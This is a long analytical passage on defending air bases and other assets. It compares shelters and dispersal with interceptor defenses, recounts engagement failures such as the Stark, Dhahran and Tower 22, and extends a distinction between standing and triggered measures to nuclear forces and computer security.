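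That comparison assumes that the unsheltered aircraft are crowded together in the open, but spreading them out costs less than building concrete shelters. If forty aircraft were parked far apart, the same attack would destroy sixteen. Shelters would then save only eight more, and the chance of an attack would have to be at least one in two to justify their cost. Shugart and Walton concede that other passive measures usually cost less and give a better return, but argue that a base needs several kinds of protection at once. Wide spacing is also hard to achieve, and they cite a 1999 RAND estimate that one accurate Chinese missile with submunitions could damage scores of fighters parked at the usual intervals.

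The other main objection to shelters is that they can't be moved, and nobody knows where the next war will be. Vick and Ashby say one advantage of dispersal is that it doesn't require huge investments at bases that may not be needed in the next war. The Pentagon has not decided whether to keep all of its damaged bases in the Middle East. The objection is weaker for bases at home, where the most expensive aircraft are kept. Walton calls it foolish to buy B-21 bombers for more than $600 million each and not build them shelters for about $30 million.

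The Air Force could also keep its aircraft out of range. In October 2026 American B-1B bombers abruptly left a British air base, and Trevithick (2026), in *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat*, blamed their departure on the lack of cover against drones. But Shugart and Walton estimate that nearby airfields can keep three to five times as much airpower over the battlefield as distant ones.

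Congress has supported shelters more than the Air Force has, and has authorized $289 million for hardened shelters on Guam that the service never requested. Since the Iran war, the Air Force has announced plans to take over the air defense of its own bases, and its top officer has said that not having such defenses contributed to the destruction (Altman, 2026, *Air Force Announces New Plans To Take Over Defending Its Own Bases*). Its plans for physical protection are more tentative. In November it was considering nets to protect the F-35 fighters at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida from drones, and was still debating hardening internally (Trevithick, 2026, *Netting To Shield F-35s At Tyndall AFB From Drone Attacks*).

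## How active defense works and the decisions it requires

An interceptor battery protects an air base only if people and machines complete a series of steps between the first sign of a missile and its arrival.

### From detection to launch

In American doctrine, the steps of active defense are to detect an object, track it, identify it, commit a weapon to it, engage it and assess the result. Satellites usually detect the launch of a ballistic missile and cue a ground radar to search the right part of the sky. The radar's returns become a track once a computer or an operator evaluates them and gives the object a label that every unit in the area can use.

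Identification means deciding whether the object is friendly or hostile. The best evidence is a sighting or a coded reply from the aircraft's transponder. When crews have neither, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow them to judge by behavior. Friendly aircraft have agreed routes, altitudes and times, so a crew may presume that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly and that one ignoring them is hostile. The second presumption endangers a friendly pilot who is lost and has a broken transponder.

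Committing a weapon means preparing to use it, for example by sending a fighter toward the object or having a battery aim at it. Permission to commit doesn't include permission to fire. The Joint Chiefs treat commitment and engagement as separate decisions, even when the same unit has the authority to make both.

After firing, the crew checks whether the interceptor hit. If time remains, the crew can fire again at only the missiles that survived. This method, called shoot-look-shoot, saves interceptors. If there is no time to check, the crew has to decide at the start how many interceptors to fire at each missile.

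### Who may order fire

Engagement authority is the right to order fire on an identified threat. The commander of all American forces in a theater holds it and normally delegates it to the area air defense commander, who may pass it down as far as a single battery.

How far down the chain of command the authority to fire goes depends on the threat. In the Joint Chiefs' example, the smallest short-range units may fire at cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may fire at ballistic missiles, but only a sector commander or someone higher may order fire on enemy aircraft. A stricter rule for aircraft makes sense because an unknown aircraft may be an airliner or an allied jet, whereas nothing friendly flies like a ballistic missile. A senior commander may also keep the authority to fire so that a junior officer doesn't widen a war. For the system that defends American territory against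 intercontinental missiles, that authority comes from the President.

A battery normally operates under centralized control, asking permission to fire on each aircraft. Under decentralized control, it fires according to standing rules while a headquarters watches and intervenes only when necessary. If the battery loses all communications, it operates autonomously under the last rules it received, and its commander takes full responsibility.

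A separate setting, the weapons control status, determines what a crew may shoot at. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at objects identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly, including objects it can't identify.

A base commander needs to have this authority before an attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper, recommends delegating it to the lowest practical level. It warns that inside the United States, where base commanders work under federal law and share responsibility for the airspace with civilian agencies, coordination can delay a response unless everyone involved has agreed on the arrangements in advance.

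When time is short, doctrine relies on preplanned responses. Staff officers decide beforehand what units will do if, for instance, a cruise missile appears or communications fail, and the units rehearse it. The Joint Chiefs consider this especially important against ballistic missiles. They also advise writing the rules so that crews can normally engage ballistic and cruise missiles as soon as they detect them. A crew then doesn't have to work out what to do, but it still has to recognize in time that the plan applies.

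### How much time there is

American crews have at most 30 minutes for the whole sequence against an intercontinental ballistic missile, according to the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank. Shorter-range missiles leave less time. A Scud covers about a mile a second, and launch warnings in 1991 gave Israelis no more than five minutes.

A cruise missile is slower, but it flies low, so the curve of the earth hides it from surface radar until it is close. The Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, skims the sea at just under the speed of sound and covers ten nautical miles in about a minute.

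Drones can be slower still, which in principle gives defenders the most time, but they are small, and radar operators may miss them or mistake them for birds. In the 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, about four minutes passed between the first radar contact and the explosion, roughly as much time as Israelis had against a supersonic Scud.

### Attacks that nobody engaged

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship was in international waters, and the United States wasn't at war with Iraq. A radar aircraft had reported the fighter about an hour earlier, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the Stark's crew was tracking it continuously by the time it turned toward the ship from thirty miles away. The first missile hit less than five minutes after that turn.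 Thirty-seven sailors died, and the ship never fired a weapon.

The investigation report that the U.S. Navy (2018) later released attributes the failure to an assumption by the officer in charge of the ship's weapons that the fighter would pass harmlessly, as others had. His team was preparing to collect data for a routine report. The captain was in his cabin, and the second-in-command stood near the weapons officer for the last five minutes without asking what was going on. When the officer finally tried to ready the ship, two of the posts that controlled its weapons were empty, and the last-ditch gun was still on standby. The crew sent its first radio warning when the fighter was about 12 nautical miles away and a second 37 seconds later, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The crew aimed the ship's fire-control radar at the fighter about five seconds before the first missile hit.

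On February 25, 1991, a Scud missile struck an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans, although a Patriot battery was there to defend the area. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. The radar tracked a Scud by predicting where it would be next and searching only there. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and converting the count to seconds introduced a tiny rounding error that grew the longer the system ran. After 100 hours the clock was off by about a third of a second, which shifted the search area by 687 meters. The radar searched the wrong place, and the battery never engaged the missile.

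The crew on February 25 could not have made up for this without knowing about the error. Israeli crews had reported a loss of accuracy two weeks earlier. The Army had corrected the software and warned its units that "very long run times" could spoil the aim, but it didn't tell them that about twenty hours was long enough to do so. Switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

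Almost every step failed at Tower 22, where a drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 on January 28, 2024. The Army's investigation, obtained by The Washington Post (2025), concluded that the watch team had failed to assess an unidentified aircraft on its radar. The team was watching an American drone land at the time. A warning about militia threats about 90 minutes earlier had led only to advice to stay vigilant. Some soldiers said they had seen two objects on the screen and took them for birds or thought they were too far away to matter. An enlisted soldier rather than an officer was in charge of the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

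Even a better crew would have had few options. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had turned down the base's request for a weapon that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. Tower 22 had only electronic jammers. An alert crew could have tried the jammers and ordered everyone into the bunkers, but nobody gave that order until after the explosion.

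The Army has also investigated a drone strike that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on March 1, 2026. In August, Senator Baldwin (2026) was still asking for the findings to be made public, so it is unclear whether crews in the recent war made the same mistakes.

### Engagements of the wrong target

Fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the same region. On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had taken off seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some console operators reported that it was descending toward the ship, although the ship's recordings showed it climbing. The defense secretary approved the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal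 Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) less than seven weeks later.

Each crew had a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was dangerous, and radio calls to the aircraft didn't resolve the question. The Stark's officer waited for better evidence, while the Vincennes's captain, who knew what had happened to the Stark, fired. A navy can tell its captains to fire sooner or wait longer, but with the same sensors and the same time, reducing the risk of failing to stop an attack increases the risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft, and vice versa.

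The Joint Chiefs say that when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, perhaps with nuclear or chemical warheads, a commander may have to accept less certain identification and a greater risk of hitting friendly aircraft so that fewer attackers get through.

### What automation changes

Some systems, including the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defense system, can identify objects automatically, and some can also fire without an order for each target. Computers are much faster than a crew that has to confer, but people still make the decision to fire. Engineers and commanders make most of it in advance, when they specify which speeds, altitudes and headings count as a missile. The crew makes the rest when it switches on the automatic mode, which can be hours before an attack. The Stark's last-resort gun, the Phalanx, was built to find and shoot incoming missiles by itself, but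 it was on standby when the missiles came.

The people who write the rules can think carefully and test their work, which a crew under attack can't do. But they have to foresee every situation, and a mistake affects every battery that uses the same software. The Joint Chiefs warn that automatic identification can lead crews to shoot at friendly or civilian aircraft or to let an enemy through.

The error at Dhahran let an enemy missile through, and in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft hadn't answered the battery's electronic query. The battery also lacked a working link to its headquarters, where someone might have recognized the aircraft.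 Ten days later another Patriot crew shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that the batteries had looked at friendly aircraft probably millions of times, while Iraq fired very few missiles. Even a very reliable system will make some mistakes over that many looks. If it misidentified a friendly aircraft once in every million looks, three million looks would lead to about three mistaken engagements.

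The task force recommended more human involvement. A crew can supervise an automatic battery and stop it, and the emergency order "hold fire" in military doctrine also requires crews to try to stop interceptors already in the air. But to veto a mistaken launch, the crew has to notice the mistake within seconds, so the time pressure returns. Active defense therefore requires a decision about whether to accept the errors of a fast system or the delays of a supervised one.

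### Running out of interceptors

An attacker can saturate a defense by firing more weapons at once than the defender can intercept, even if the crew makes no mistakes. Spare interceptors in a warehouse don't help, because only those already on the launchers can be fired in time. The Joint Chiefs therefore recommend passive measures at every location, including those with interceptor batteries.

Depletion is slower and affects a whole country. In April 2026, CSIS estimated that the United States had 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war with Iran and had fired as many as 1,430 of them in 39 days, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *US burned through half or more of critical missile interceptors* reports that CSIS's lower estimate of the number fired was about 45 percent of the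 stock. After fighting resumed in the summer, CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 interceptors remained, roughly a third of the prewar number, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

The figures for THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, are less settled. In April CSIS assumed a prewar stock of 360 interceptors and thought that crews might have fired 290. By July its prewar figure was 452, with 234 to 278 left, so crews had fired between 38 and 48 percent. CSIS based these estimates on public information about production and use (Army Times, 2026), so neither prewar figure is an official count. Its estimate of the war's cost also assumes that crews used shoot-look-shoot, and that American rather than allied crews shot down 40 to 60 percent of what Iran launched.

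Despite this uncertainty, the main problem is that armies can fire interceptors much faster than factories can make them. The Payne Institute, a research center in Colorado, estimated that American crews fired 198 THAAD interceptors in the first 16 days. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, can make about 96 a year and plans to raise that to 400, according to Small Wars Journal.

Commanders have to make more choices when they have fewer interceptors. They can't protect everything, so they already list the places that interceptors will defend, and doctrine advises them to set stock levels below which crews must fire more sparingly. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that commanders may now have to take more risks with each interception. There are no good substitutes against ballistic missiles, because the Navy ships that could help are generally too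 far away.

In an earlier war, in 2025, Israel was running short of interceptors, which may have let more Iranian missiles through. According to JINSA, a Washington think tank that studies Israeli and American security, 8 percent got through in the first week and 16 percent in the second half of the war. Iran may also have learned to attack more effectively, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

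Drones make depletion worse because they are cheap to build in large numbers. In a handbook issued in August 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force tells defenders to try to keep a drone from achieving its purpose and to disrupt it before they shoot, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*. Jamming a drone saves an interceptor, but it gives the crew another decision to make in the same few minutes.

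### The airfield with interceptors

The base in the earlier example has forty aircraft, either in four open groups of ten or in eighty shelters, half of them empty. Twenty missiles attack it. Suppose it also has a battery with thirty interceptors, each with a 0.8 probability of stopping a missile, and the crew fires two at every missile until the interceptors run out.

Each missile the battery engages has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of getting past both interceptors. On average, 0.6 of the fifteen engaged missiles get through, along with all five that the battery can't engage, for a total of 5.6. Each missile that gets through destroys 0.4 sheltered aircraft on average, so the expected loss is 2.2 aircraft instead of eight. For aircraft in the open, the expected loss is still about 34 of the forty if the five unengaged missiles are spread over all four groups, because one missile usually destroys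 a group.

The crew could do better if it could tell where the missiles were heading. It could then leave only one group undefended, so that the five missiles it didn't engage were all aimed at that group, and the expected loss in the open would fall to 14.5. If it knew that exactly twenty missiles were coming, it could fire one interceptor at each and a second at ten of them, and only 2.4 missiles would get through on average. But a crew that sees the first few missiles seldom knows how many will follow.

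Having time for shoot-look-shoot improves the defense most. The crew fires one interceptor at each of the twenty missiles, sees which survive, usually about four, and divides the remaining ten interceptors among them. On average, 0.2 missiles get through.

| What the battery does | Missiles that get through | Aircraft lost in the open | Aircraft lost in shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because no order to fire comes | 20 | 40 | 8 |
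| Fires two interceptors at each of fifteen missiles | 5.6 | about 34 | 2.2 |
| Fires one at each missile, looks, then fires the other ten | 0.2 | fewer than 2 | 0.1 |

An unsheltered base with a good crew and enough time therefore loses fewer aircraft than a sheltered base with no battery. But that assumes the battery always fires. Whenever it doesn't, for any of the reasons seen on the Stark or at Dhahran, the unsheltered base loses all forty aircraft. On average, it loses fewer aircraft than the sheltered base only if its battery fails to fire in fewer than about one in six attacks.

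The example also assumes that interceptors fail independently. A software error like the one at Dhahran would make all thirty useless at once. A second salvo of twenty missiles, arriving before the base gets more interceptors, would do as much damage as if the base had never had any.

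## Which passive measures still need a decision in time

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2017 that passive measures, including camouflage, dispersal and hardening, are "highly reliant" on intelligence and warning. This is an odd claim to make about hardening. Intelligence helps a commander decide when and where to build a shelter, but a finished shelter protects an aircraft whether or not anyone saw the missile coming. The Joint Chiefs also advise hardening in peacetime whenever possible.

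Other passive measures do need a decision in time. A warning triggers them, and it may be general (attacks are imminent) or specific (only certain units or areas are in danger). Someone still has to choose a response, because the Joint Chiefs advise against tying a specific action automatically to a change in the warning level. Camouflage may or may not need such a decision, since a unit can keep its vehicles under nets all the time or cover them when it learns that an enemy satellite is about to pass overhead.

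### Taking cover and moving away

Al Asad, an air base in Iraq, had no defense against ballistic missiles when Iran attacked it on January 8, 2020, in retaliation for the American killing of an Iranian general. About 2,000 American troops were based there. Iran fired 16 missiles, and 11 landed on the base, each with a warhead of more than 1,000 pounds. Nobody died, according to CBS News' *Inside the attack that almost sent the U.S. to war with Iran*.

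The defenders had hours to prepare, because American intelligence had learned that Iran was fueling missiles. Soldiers began moving people and weapons into bunkers nearly eight hours before the attack, according to two Iraqi officers quoted in Reuters' *Hours of forewarning saved U.S., Iraqi lives from Iran's missile attack* (2020). The base also evacuated more than 50 aircraft and 1,000 troops. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, delayed the evacuation until Iran had downloaded its last commercial satellite photo of the day, so that the Iranians would still expect to hit a full flight line. At 11:30 p.m., about two hours before the first missile landed, an officer ordered people to take cover, according to KSL's *US troops in Iraq got warning hours before Iranian attack*.

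WBUR's *The Aftermath Of Iran's Missile Attack On An Iraqi Base* reports that the base had roughly 15 minutes' notice of the missiles themselves. That is enough time to run to a bunker but hardly enough to fly out fifty aircraft. McKenzie later estimated that without the evacuation the United States might have lost 20 to 30 aircraft and 100 to 150 people. He ordered the evacuation, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the missiles did hit sleeping quarters and aircraft hangars.

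Taking cover worked less well than the death toll suggests. Most of the bunkers could withstand only small rockets and mortar rounds. One officer ran from his bunker to escape a fire and found about 40 people squeezing into another that was meant for ten. Doctors later diagnosed more than 100 brain injuries. Some soldiers had to stay outside to guard against a ground assault. The defenders also had to decide when to leave cover, because the missiles came in waves, in some cases more than an hour apart. An officer quoted in CSIS's *Uncomfortable Lessons* thought that Iran had timed the waves to catch people coming out.

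Protecting civilians with a siren depends on a similar chain of events. A sensor has to detect the missile, someone has to sound the siren, and people have to hear it, believe it and reach shelter. Israelis had five minutes of warning in 1991, which is too little to reach a shelter ten minutes' walk away. Israel has since required reinforced rooms in new homes, which shortens the walk. A family that sleeps in the reinforced room doesn't need the siren.

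A warning can also lead people to take the wrong precaution. Goldman and Arquilla (2014) note in *Cyber Analogies* that American commanders received warnings before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but that their responses made the fleet more vulnerable to air attack. The Army's commander in Hawaii expected sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them. This was a sensible passive defense against saboteurs, but it made the aircraft easy targets for bombers.

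On September 27, 2026, a farmer reported men with several vans near RAF Fairford, a British base from which American B-1 bombers had been striking Iran. Police found petrol in the vans, and the scare forced the evacuation of 85 homes (Hürriyet Daily News, *US withdraws all bomber aircraft from UK airbase*). About a week later, the United States had flown all dozen bombers home (Herbst-Bayliss, 2026, *US removes B-1 bombers from UK base amid security concerns*). The withdrawal put the bombers out of danger, but it depended on a farmer noticing the men and on a threat that left the Americans several days to act.

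In November The Times and Sky News reported that the Royal Air Force was moving its aircraft into hangars and hardened shelters overnight because of the drone threat. The Ministry of Defence didn't confirm this, according to New Vision's *UK moving military planes into hangars amid drone threat* (2026). If the reports are right, ground crews tow the aircraft inside each evening without waiting for a drone sighting.

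### A test for standing measures

A planner can separate these cases by asking three questions about a measure. After the attack begins:

1. Does someone or something have to detect it?
2. Does someone or something have to identify it, meaning tell it apart from a harmless event or a different kind of attack?
3. Does someone or something have to authorize or carry out an action?

If all three answers are no, it is a standing measure, which protects without anyone detecting, deciding or doing anything once the attack is under way. If any answer is yes, it is a triggered measure, which protects only after a sensor or a person sets it off.

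The test's result depends on when the attack begins. If Iran's attack on Al Asad began with the first launch, the evacuation was already complete and would count as standing, even though it happened only because analysts noticed the fueling and a general acted on it. For this test, an attack therefore begins with the first sign a defender could notice. By that definition, the evacuation gets three yeses, and so does the withdrawal from Fairford.

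The answer to all three questions is no for an aircraft behind the closed doors of a concrete shelter, and for one that is always parked far from its neighbors. Flying aircraft to other airfields on warning is a triggered measure, although doctrine calls both this and spaced parking dispersal. Militarnyi's *Britain Begins Sheltering Fighter Jets in Hardened Hangars Amid Drone Attack Threats* (2026) reports that the Royal Air Force has practiced spreading its aircraft among airfields, and that its chief has said it is preparing for a situation in which no British base can count on protection. That dispersal would be standing if the aircraft spread out before the first sign of an attack, and triggered if they did so afterward.

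The same bunker can also be a standing measure for someone already inside and a triggered one for someone who has to run to it. British fighter aircraft kept in shelters overnight have standing protection until morning, but if drones came at noon, someone would have to notice them and move the aircraft under cover.

Runway repair is triggered because people have to find and fill the craters. But crews do this after the bombs have fallen, and repairs that start late are still useful, though the damage lasts longer. An order to take cover is worthless if it comes a minute late. The test therefore shows only that a measure depends on action during an attack, so a planner also has to ask how much time there is to act.

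### Triggers, choices and upkeep

Some triggered measures need no human decision during the attack. In a building with sprinklers, the heat of a fire breaks a small glass bulb and releases the water. Engineers made the decision when they chose the temperature at which the bulb breaks. A commander, however, has to decide whether to empty an air base while the attack develops, with incomplete information and little time.

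The rehearsed plans of missile crews fall between the two, because the response is prepared in advance but someone still has to recognize that the plan applies.

A trigger set in advance avoids the delay of making a decision, but like an automatic missile battery, it works only against attacks its designers foresaw. Unlike a fire that sets off sprinklers, an attacker can deliberately avoid the trigger, as when a pilot flies low to evade the radar that would sound the siren. An attacker can also set off a trigger deliberately. Most work at Al Asad stopped from about 11 p.m. until 4 a.m., and an enemy might cause some of that disruption by fueling missiles it never meant to fire. The Joint Chiefs also point out that crews can't stay on high alert indefinitely.

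Standing measures also depend on people, but mostly before the attack. Soldiers have to replace torn camouflage nets and fix jammed shelter doors. Unlike a trigger, this upkeep follows a schedule, whether or not anyone has seen signs of an attack. The nightly towing of British fighters was upkeep, as was the wartime blackout that British households observed every evening.

An inspector can find a jammed door on an ordinary day and have it repaired, but a commander may learn only during an attack that the night shift doesn't know who can order people into the bunkers. Upkeep is easy to neglect because nothing bad happens on most of the days when people skip it. People can also put off building a standing measure, as the US Air Force did with shelters.

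### Combining the two divisions

Whether a measure is active or passive doesn't settle whether it is standing or triggered, so there are four combinations.

| | Standing | Triggered |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Concrete shelter with the aircraft inside; permanent wide spacing; plywood decoy; spare runway | Evacuation; siren and bunker; flying aircraft out on warning; smoke against an incoming bomb; runway repair |
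| **Active** | Minefield; jammer that runs all day, if it counts as active | Patriot battery; fighters; flares; jammer that a crew aims at an approaching drone |

Minefields are the hardest to classify. It seems better not to count physical contact with the attacker as detection, which makes a simple pressure mine a standing measure. Its fuze is a kind of sensor, so a strict definition of detection would make every mine triggered, but the fuze responds only when a vehicle or person is already on top of it. An anti-drone net likewise does nothing until a drone flies into it, and we wouldn't say that the net has to detect the drone. A naval mine that detects engine noise and lets small ships pass is triggered, because it has to distinguish one target from another and could get this wrong.

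The minefield also suggests why there are so few active standing measures. A pressure mine can't identify who steps on it, so it kills friendly soldiers and, long after the war, farmers. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers those a victim sets off, but still allows a soldier to fire a similar device by hand after seeing the target. A concrete roof doesn't need to identify anyone because it doesn't harm friendly pilots who fly over it. Most weapons are too dangerous to leave running without a way to tell enemies from everyone else, and that need makes them triggered rather than standing measures.

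Another weakness of standing measures is that an enemy can study them at leisure. Engineers can clear a path through an unwatched minefield, so armies try to keep their minefields under observation and within range of their guns. A minefield guarded this way mainly delays the enemy, and the defenders still have to act.

### Nuclear forces that could wait

In the 1950s, most American nuclear weapons depended on bombers crowded onto a few bases. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 RAND paper by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, so the number of weapons held before a war is a poor measure of it. He also criticized writers who assumed that Soviet bombers would give plenty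 of warning by flying in a mass over the Arctic and through the American radar line.

A vulnerable force also affects how leaders behave before a war. In RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), Wohlstetter and Fred Hoffman warned that such a force would make the United States "trigger happy", because the country could do serious damage only by striking first. The Soviet Union would know this and so would also have a reason to strike first. If the force could survive an attack, neither side would gain much by going first.

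Air & Space Forces Magazine drew a different lesson when it discussed Wohlstetter's paper in 1959. It agreed that only the surviving weapons counted, but concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming". Extra bombers help less if they stand on the same bases, because one bomb can destroy fifty aircraft as easily as ten.

Most ways of protecting the bombers were passive, but someone had to decide to use them in time. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) recommended that the Air Force scatter its medium bombers among domestic airfields in an emergency, which required someone to recognize the emergency. By 1960 about a third of the bombers stood ready to take off within fifteen minutes. To escape an attack, they needed radar to detect it, officers to judge that it was real, and a commander to order the takeoff.

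A commander who launched bombers on a false warning could correct the mistake, because bombers can turn around. RAND researchers proposed that crews who took off on a warning should fly to a set point and go home unless they received a further order to attack. The President then didn't have to decide on war when radar first detected a possible attack, and a false alarm wasted little more than fuel.

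The 1959 paper also recommended keeping some B-52 bombers in the air as an emergency measure. A bomber already flying when an attack begins needs no warning, but maintaining this protection took constant flights, which used up fuel and crews and led to accidents. The Air Force ended the flights after crashes scattered radioactive material in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

Missiles changed the problem because they can't be recalled, so launching one on a false alarm is irreversible. In the early 1960s the United States began protecting its missiles so that it could wait to launch them, putting Minuteman missiles in concrete silos miles apart and sending Polaris missiles to sea in submarines. A silo with its lid closed gets three noes in the test, and so does a submarine that the enemy can't find. The President still had to decide whether to retaliate, but no longer within minutes. He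 could let incoming warheads land, learn who had sent them and how many had come, and then decide how to respond.

This protection covered only the weapons. Cities were as exposed as before, and their safety depended on the enemy's fear of retaliation. Headquarters and radio links also needed protection so that orders to retaliate could get through. In a 1960 article, *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter described a reliable ability to strike back as neither automatic nor easy.

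### Accurate missiles and the return of the deadline

A silo withstands anything except a very close hit, so its protection depends on how badly the enemy aims. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If that distance is *c*, and a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *r*, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is approximately

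P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

Suppose that *r* is 300 meters and that the enemy attacks 1,000 silos.

| Circular error probable | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 meters | 6% | 940 | 883 |
| 200 meters | 79% | 210 | 44 |

The silos have the same concrete in both rows. Halving the miss distance helps the attacker as much as multiplying the warhead's explosive yield by eight, because the destructive radius grows with the cube root of the yield. By the 1970s a single missile could also carry several warheads. A missile with ten warheads could attack five silos twice, so an attacker could destroy more missiles than it used.

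The calculation assumes that every warhead works and that the first explosion doesn't wreck the second warhead on its way in, so it overstates the danger by an amount nobody could test. But the trend was clear enough to worry both governments. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) examines the American ability to destroy Soviet nuclear weapons, which was the problem as the Soviet Union faced it. Ordinary bunkers have since lost some of their protection in the same way. According to CSIS's analysis of Al Asad, Iran's missiles had reached an accuracy of about 50 meters, at which conventional warheads become reliable against small or hardened targets.

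A silo that can no longer survive an attack is still a standing measure, but an inadequate one. The test identifies measures that don't depend on a timely decision, and a planner has to check separately whether they are strong enough. When standing protection weakens, people tend to go back to a trigger. For the silos, that meant launching the missiles on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrived, which again required a decision within minutes, this time one that nobody could reverse.

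Detection and confirmation use up part of the half hour before an intercontinental missile arrives, and the warnings were sometimes wrong. In 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had run a training exercise on the live system. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it an error. Both sides avoided disaster because people took the time to question the warning, and launching on warning leaves little time for that.

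Leaders can save some of that time by delegating authority in advance. Goldman and Arquilla describe this as an inexpensive answer to three conflicting demands: the weapons must always be available, must never be used against the intentions of political leaders, and must stay under civilian control. But it leaves awkward questions, such as how far down the chain of command the authority should go and whether a leader can take it back. Delegation also shortens only the wait for permission. It doesn't make it easier for the officer to judge whether the warning is real.

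Submarines have been the best reason for leaders not to launch on warning, since enough would survive to retaliate even if every silo were lost. They have standing protection only at sea, because a submarine in port is an easier target than a silo. Even at sea, they are protected only as long as the enemy can't find them, which is harder for a navy to check than the condition of a concrete roof. An enemy that learned to track submarines would have strong reason to keep that secret.

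## Passive and active defense of computer systems

Many people in computer security use "active defense" to mean hacking back, which is breaking into the machines an attack seems to come from. *Active Cyber Defense*, a 2017 book chapter by Denning and Strawser, proposes a wider meaning based on air defense. It takes the Joint Chiefs of Staff's definitions and replaces "air and missile" with "cyber". Under these definitions, active cyber defense is direct defensive action against cyber threats, and passive cyber defense is every other defensive measure against them.

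Adapting the military definition to computer systems doesn't clarify what counts as direct action. Denning and Strawser therefore add that an active defense acts against a specific threat, while a passive one protects against many possible threats. The Joint Chiefs' planning rule about specific inbound threats makes nearly the same distinction.

### From encryption to botnets

Encryption is passive in this scheme because it makes a stolen file unreadable without preventing the theft. Denning and Strawser also count backups, user training, limits on administrators' powers and fixes for software flaws as passive.

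A login screen that only refuses wrong passwords is a passive defense, since an intruder can keep guessing. One that locks the account after three failed attempts has an active element, because it shuts out that particular intruder, though only from that account and perhaps only temporarily.

Firewalls, which filter network traffic, can also be part of either kind of defense. A fixed rule that blocks all traffic to an unused port (a numbered entrance to the computer) is passive because it closes the port to everyone. The firewall becomes part of an active defense when another program detects hostile traffic and changes the firewall's rules to block it.

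An intrusion detection system watches for signs of an attack and raises an alarm. Denning and Strawser consider it more passive than active because it only warns. But according to *Active Cyber Defense: A Vision for Real-Time Cyber Defense*, a paper from the US National Security Agency, the Defense Department defined active cyber defense in 2011 as a real-time capability to "discover, detect, analyze, and mitigate" threats. The department therefore counts an alarm as passive in air defense but as part of active defense in computer security.

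Denning and Strawser's main example of active defense is the Coreflood takedown of April 2011. Coreflood was a botnet, a network of more than two million infected computers that criminals used to steal passwords and money. A US court let a nonprofit organization replace the criminals' control servers with its own. Whenever an infected computer contacted the new servers for instructions, they sent a command that stopped the malicious program. The program started again after each reboot and got the same command. Officials didn't delete the program, partly because they feared damaging people's computers. Denning and Strawser compare the takedown to jamming hijackers' radio and ordering them to land. They regard it as defense even though the officials acted on other people's computers without asking.

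Denning and Strawser's classification of decoys is less convincing. A honeypot is an isolated computer that looks worth attacking, so that intruders waste time on it while the defenders watch. They call honeypots active and compare them to the decoys that draw missiles away from aircraft, but the military definition they quote lists deception as a passive measure. A honeypot that waits on a network for any intruder is more like a plywood aircraft left on an airfield than a flare fired to divert a missile, so by air doctrine it should be passive.

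Some digital decoys resemble flares. In 2011 the government of Georgia found a hacker stealing its documents and deliberately let the hacker infect one of its computers. Officials had put spyware on that computer in a file titled "Georgian-NATO Agreement". When the hacker downloaded the file, the spyware photographed the hacker through the webcam. This was active defense because the officials laid the bait for one person.

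### Which digital defenses are standing measures

Applying the test for standing measures to software raises the question of what counts as detection. A login screen checks everyone who tries to log in, but it responds the same way to a thief and to an employee who has forgotten the password, whether or not an attack is under way. It seems best to treat it like a locked door, which protects a house without detecting burglars.

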